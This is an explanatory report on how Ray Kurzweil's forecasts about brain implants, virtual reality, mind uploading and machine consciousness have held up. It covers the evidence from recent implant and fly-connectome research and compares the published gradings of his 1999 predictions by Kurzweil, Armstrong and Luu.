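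Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, moves a cursor by thought, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. J.R. could do that in 1998, but Arbaugh's implant has about a thousand electrodes and gives him much finer control. Implants that decode speech have improved more. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A computer used signals from 256 electrodes to turn his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

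### Memory prostheses and healthy users

Kurzweil forecast that implants would enhance human abilities in the 2020s, and restoring speech or movement does not meet that forecast. The closest work to enhancement comes from Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, whose brain-like circuits Kurzweil praised in the 2008 text.

Berger's group designed a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories. The device records neurons in one part of the hippocampus and uses a mathematical model to predict the firing pattern that should follow in a second part when a memory forms. It then stimulates that part with the predicted pattern.

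In 2018 Berger, Robert Hampson of Wake Forest and their colleagues reported tests on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for diagnosis. The patients saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation with their own patterns of neural activity improved their performance by about 35%. In a 2024 follow-up with 14 patients, which used a simpler fixed pattern for each type of image, memory changed markedly in about 22% of the cases tested, sometimes for the worse.

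These experiments show that an implant can affect human memory and sometimes improve it. They don't fulfil the forecast, because the volunteers were patients and the benefit appeared in short laboratory tests. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* likewise lists studies only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss.

Healthy people also have little reason to volunteer. Speaking 32 words a minute transformed the Davis patient's life, but most people speak more than four times as fast without surgery. An enhancing implant has to outperform a healthy body by enough to justify brain surgery. The decade has three years left, so a small trial in healthy people could still fulfil the weakest version of the forecast, but widespread use in the 2020s is no longer realistic.

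### Virtual reality fed to the brain

Kurzweil's stricter 1999 forecast for 2030, a virtual world fed straight to the brain, also required implants to intercept the signals that move the user's limbs. The technology is far from this, even for vision alone. PRIMA, a retinal implant for people with age-related macular degeneration, has 378 light-sensitive pixels, while each optic nerve has about a million fibres. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with PRIMA could read smaller letters on an eye chart than before. That is a major medical advance, but patients see the letters in a small black-and-white patch.

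The 1999 forecast will therefore almost certainly fail. A headset may already meet the looser 2008 version for sight and sound, but it doesn't provide the rest of what was promised, which was any type of experience, including sex, with anyone at any distance. Simulated touch remains crude, and the user still feels the real floor and chair.

### Uploading and the limits of a wiring diagram

Kurzweil gave two incompatible dates for routine uploading, 2040 and the second half of the century. For a first success, he gave 2029 in one interview, and at the 2000 symposium he used 2035 as the year when a computer might run a copy of his brain.

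None of these dates has arrived, so the best test is whether researchers can upload anything simpler than a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report having none.

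A connectome does not supply those internal causes. It shows that one neuron connects to another, but not exactly how strongly the first affects the second, how easily the second fires, or how experience changes the connection. Hormones and other chemicals alter all of these. Modellers can estimate the missing values from recordings of living neurons, but many different sets of values may fit the same recordings.

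The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, but none is a full emulation.

Fly models have advanced faster. In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a model of FlyWire's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The connection strengths never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn or form memories, a defect that would make an upload useless to anyone hoping to live on in it.

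After the male fly's map appeared in September, hobbyists connected it to video games and robots. Neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

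Simulating a brain is limited more by a shortage of biological data than by computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern AI chip can perform, although the model would need several times the chip's memory.

Kurzweil argued in 2000 that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, provided they understood its local processes. That strategy is reasonable, and the fly models can reproduce some behaviour from wiring and simple rules. But the models lack those local processes, including how synapses change with experience. Uploading a person by 2029 is out of reach, and doing so by 2035 would require success with a mouse very soon.

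### Whether the copy would be conscious, and the same person

Making a perfect copy would not settle whether it was conscious or whether it was the person who was scanned. Kurzweil raised both questions himself, and John Searle pressed the first in his 1999 review of the book.

Searle argued that a computer program only manipulates symbols by rule, and that this is not enough for understanding. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that more computing power would not make a computer conscious, because the computer would only follow its rules faster. He accepted that the brain is a machine and that people might build a conscious artificial one, but it would have to duplicate the brain's physical power to produce consciousness.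 He thought a computer model of the brain would not do this, just as a computer model of the stomach would not digest food.

Kurzweil replied that the person in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor. He understands English although none of his neurons does, because understanding belongs to the whole pattern of activity. He also argued that Searle's reasoning would rule out human understanding, since a brain only shifts chemicals and electrical charges that mean nothing by themselves. He considered the comparison with a clerk and a rulebook misleading because the machines he predicted would copy the brain's organisation in full.

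Kurzweil's reply shows that the Chinese room is not a proof, because the whole may understand something that one part does not. But the reply doesn't establish that the whole is conscious. The dispute is about whether consciousness depends on the brain's organisation, which a computer could copy, or on some physical property that it could not. Searle never identified that property, and Kurzweil conceded that no objective test could detect consciousness. A successful upload would therefore fulfil the forecast about behaviour but leave open whether the upload was conscious.

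The second question remains even if Searle is wrong. In the text on Scientific American's website, Kurzweil imagines a copy that remembers walking into the scanner and waking up in the machine, while "old Ray" is still alive in his own body. The two would have separate experiences, which is a strong reason to call them different people. Destroying the original during the scan would leave only the copy, but it would not change the copy.

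The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2009 talk Zimmer describes, saw no difference in principle between neurons and silicon. He thought the safest way to preserve identity was to replace the brain one neuron at a time while the person stayed conscious. He also suggested that a copy made after death might be good enough, since people already lose consciousness every night and wake as something like a new person. But a sleeper wakes with the same brain, which a copy would lack.

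Gradual replacement has a small experimental precedent. At the 2000 symposium, Kurzweil described researchers who had replaced some neurons in a small animal network with electronic ones. The network seemed to work as before, though he admitted that the result was not definitive. As of 2026, no implant can take over from individual neurons throughout a human brain.

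## How graders scored the 1999 predictions, and why they disagree

Published estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7% to 94%. They are based mostly on predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whose chapters on 2009 and 2019 contain more than 250 checkable statements on subjects like laptops, classrooms, roads, medicine and war. The *Scientific American* article contains about a dozen, most of them about machine intelligence and the brain. A good or bad score for the book is therefore weak evidence about uploading or merger.

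### The published scores

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 in the book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 correct and 12 essentially correct. With both categories counted as successes, his success rate was 94% in the first grading and 86% in the second.

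Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to judge them for *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013). Nine of them worked through the statements in random order, rating each on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 judgements, and one volunteer covered the whole list. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to judge.

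*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) sets out the grading rules. Armstrong gave the predictions until 2011 to come true. He told volunteers to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing a statement, and to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt. His own nine volunteers also had to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. The Youtopia instructions left that rule out, which may partly explain the Youtopia group's lower marks, since one failed statement can lower the marks of those around it.

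In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter. He had 34 assessors judge 105 statements, and 24 of them judged every one. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were rated true, 12% weakly true, 10% "cannot decide", 15% weakly false and 52% false. Two years later the engineer Dan Luu strictly graded a Wikipedia list drawn from several of Kurzweil's books and accepted four of its 59 predictions.

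| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from several books | 7% | 93% |

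Armstrong's percentages count individual verdicts rather than predictions, and Luu considers them meaningless for that reason. When Luu averaged the marks for each 2019 statement, only three of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 were close to the "false" end of the scale. But averaging is biased too, because a dissenting mark can only move an extreme score towards the middle. It also lowers the false share, from 52% of verdicts to about 30% of statements. The 12% is a reasonable measure of how often assessors called a statement true, but not of the share of predictions that came true.

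### The choices behind a score

Graders first have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2013 volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, which gives the passage a success rate of 50% even though its only interesting claim failed.

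Splitting a passage into separate predictions can also hurt a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who separates them records four failures instead of one. Keeping the passage whole can lower the score too, if every part has to be right. Luu rejected a prediction about computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded a small sample himself and found about half the predictions true to some extent. A reader who required every part to be true put the figure at 10% to 20%.

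The 172 statements also amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests, because predictions that depend on the same trend tend to succeed or fail together. Forecasts about the speed of laptops and supercomputers, for example, depend on the same trend in chips.

Some of the widest disagreements are over what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this correct, citing iPods worn on sleeves and a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets, though few readers in 1999 would have taken the prediction to mean jackets with pockets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called that essentially correct after counting the printer on a desk and treating each core of a processor as a separate computer. He thought it was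 enough that some displays built into glasses existed, since he had never said they would be common.

Graders also disagreed about how to treat predictions that came true late. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM was planning to start one in 2012. He argued that the book made its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected such things to take many decades or never happen. This is a fair answer to anyone who had called a prediction impossible. But Kurzweil also wrote that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and a three-year delay can ruin an inventor. Allowing extra time also makes any forecaster look better, because most technologies stay in use once they arrive.

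Obvious predictions are the hardest to judge. The statement about 2019 with the best average score was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The runner-up was a more impressive prediction that privacy would remain a major issue despite near-unbreakable encryption, because databases would record practically every move a person made. Armstrong did not penalize trivial predictions, since hindsight makes many things look inevitable. His rule is sensible, but it lets forecasters raise their scores by adding safe statements. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe, such as the wide use of cochlear implants, which only required slow growth to continue. Luu therefore refused to excuse the failures on the grounds that Kurzweil had made bold predictions.

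### Whether the predictions can be tested at all

John Rennie was editor in chief of *Scientific American* from 1994 to 2009, including when it published Kurzweil's article. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

Rennie's main example was a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If Kurzweil meant only that phones and tablets would take over much of a computer's work, that change had already begun, since shops were selling smartphones and pocket computers when he spoke.

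Rennie also found claims that Kurzweil could count or disown as he liked. In the book's formal discussion, Kurzweil suggested only that drugs blocking a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. But in an imaginary conversation elsewhere, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

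Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias. He complained that one of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out almost all of the 127 he considered right. He also objected to Rennie's article, but he emphasized the word "foolproof", which an editor at the magazine had inserted by mistake after Rennie approved the text.

The complaint about selection is reasonable when a critic lists only a few failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers assessed the full list for 2009 and found less than half of it true. Rennie's charge also goes too far. Assessors chose "cannot decide" for only about a tenth of their verdicts in both exercises, and in 2020 they agreed unanimously that five statements were false. Most of the predictions are testable as Kurzweil wrote them, and much of the slipperiness comes from his later defences. For example, he insisted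 that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, but Rennie cited a market survey projecting that even in 2015 they would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

### Three predictions for 2019 under three rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would routinely use translating machines in conversation. Travellers did use phone apps for this by then, but the translations were often clumsy. Luu accepted the prediction but called it almost meaningless, because any improvement since 1999 would satisfy the part about quality. A 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* counted the prediction as correct, but noted that such apps had become practical only in the previous few years. The prediction was therefore borderline for 2019, but it had come true by 2026, with live translation built into ordinary phones and earphones.

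He also predicted a life expectancy of "over one hundred". *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with 78.9 years in the United States, where life expectancy had recently fallen for three years in a row. US life expectancy was 76.7 in 1999, so the forecast required a gain of more than 23 years, but the actual gain was about two. As of 2026, no country has a life expectancy close to 100.

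Part of the problem was that Kurzweil overestimated past progress. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, whereas Luu puts the gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even half a year annually would have added only ten years by 2019, so the forecast also required medicine to advance much faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites a similar forecast he made about himself in 2009, that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen.

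The third prediction was that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be "a prevalent form of computing circuitry". The Wikipedia list that Luu graded changed this to "the dominant computing substrate", a stricter claim, but the prediction fails in either wording because chipmakers still use silicon. Researchers have made some progress. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* describes a prototype with more than two million nanotube transistors stacked on ordinary silicon circuitry. Harvard's *Publications*, a research group's page, reports that the manufacturing methods are now moving into commercial factories.

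| Prediction for 2019 | True in 2019 | True by 2026 | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation in ordinary use | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Life expectancy above 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Chips built from carbon nanotubes | No | No | Yes |

Allowing seven more years for the predictions to come true settles one doubtful case, but the two failures remain failures. Grading only on whether things changed in the predicted direction gives Kurzweil full marks, even though less than a tenth of the predicted gain in life expectancy occurred. That rule is too weak to distinguish a good forecaster from someone who simply expects technology and medicine to improve.

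### Software against hardware and biology

The same 2020 comment suggested that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. The three cases above fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence because they were hand-picked. Armstrong published an average score for each of the 105 statements about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and the highest and lowest scores only partly support the idea.

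The five statements that averaged 5 all concern virtual reality or remote presence. They include three-dimensional phone calls projected into the eyes and a fully convincing sense of touch, which both need hardware that nobody sells. At the other end of the scale, the statements about the underclass and privacy, which are mainly about society, averaged 1.3 and 1.4. The assessors split sharply over a hardware forecast, that electronic memory would have fully replaced spinning disks by 2019. It had replaced them in most new laptops but not in data centres, so the verdict depended on how strictly an assessor read "fully".

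Some of the software forecasts failed too. Kurzweil expected people to speak and gesture to their computers instead of typing, a prediction Luu readily rejected. One reader ran a statistical analysis of the assessors' marks and found no dominant pattern, which counts mildly against a sharp divide between types of technology. The suggestion is plausible but unproven. A proper test would require sorting all 105 statements into groups before looking at the scores, with a rule for mixed cases such as glasses that display captions for deaf people.

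### What would show skill

Armstrong thought that even the Youtopia group's 30% was much better than chance, but chance is hard to define for statements like these. By his nine volunteers' marks, someone who rejected every statement about 2009 would have been right slightly more often than Kurzweil, and for 2019 nearly three times as often. That would have shown no insight, since it is easy to bet against a long list of specific claims.

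A useful baseline would show how likely each statement seemed in 1999. A score of 42% would be evidence of skill if informed people had given the average statement a 20% chance, but it would be poor if they had given it 60%. The best comparison would come from technologists who had judged the same statements when the book appeared, but none of the graders had such judgments. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 results remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of a copy while in high school, and offered to look for it. Another reader suggested comparing Kurzweil's predictions with those in a 1998 book by a self-described psychic.

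Luu came closest to supplying a baseline by grading several forecasters to a similar standard. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Kurzweil's 7% looks ordinary for a futurist but poor beside Yegge's 50%. But they were forecasting different things over different periods, so a higher score may reflect a choice of easier questions rather than greater skill.

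Other forecasters have tried to make grading easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard*, attaches "by" or "no earlier than" to his dates, which removes most arguments about lateness. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 31 hits among 59 graded forecasts and warns that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of the forecasts concern unlikely events. These forecasts look only a year ahead, so their hit rate is not a baseline for Kurzweil's longer-range predictions.

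A search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no systematic regrading of the 1999 predictions. Kurzweil's own claim of more than 85% accuracy still circulates, for instance in Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds*. Armstrong has suggested grading the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, to see whether Kurzweil was about ten years too early, and in 2039, to see whether he expected change to come twice as fast as it does.
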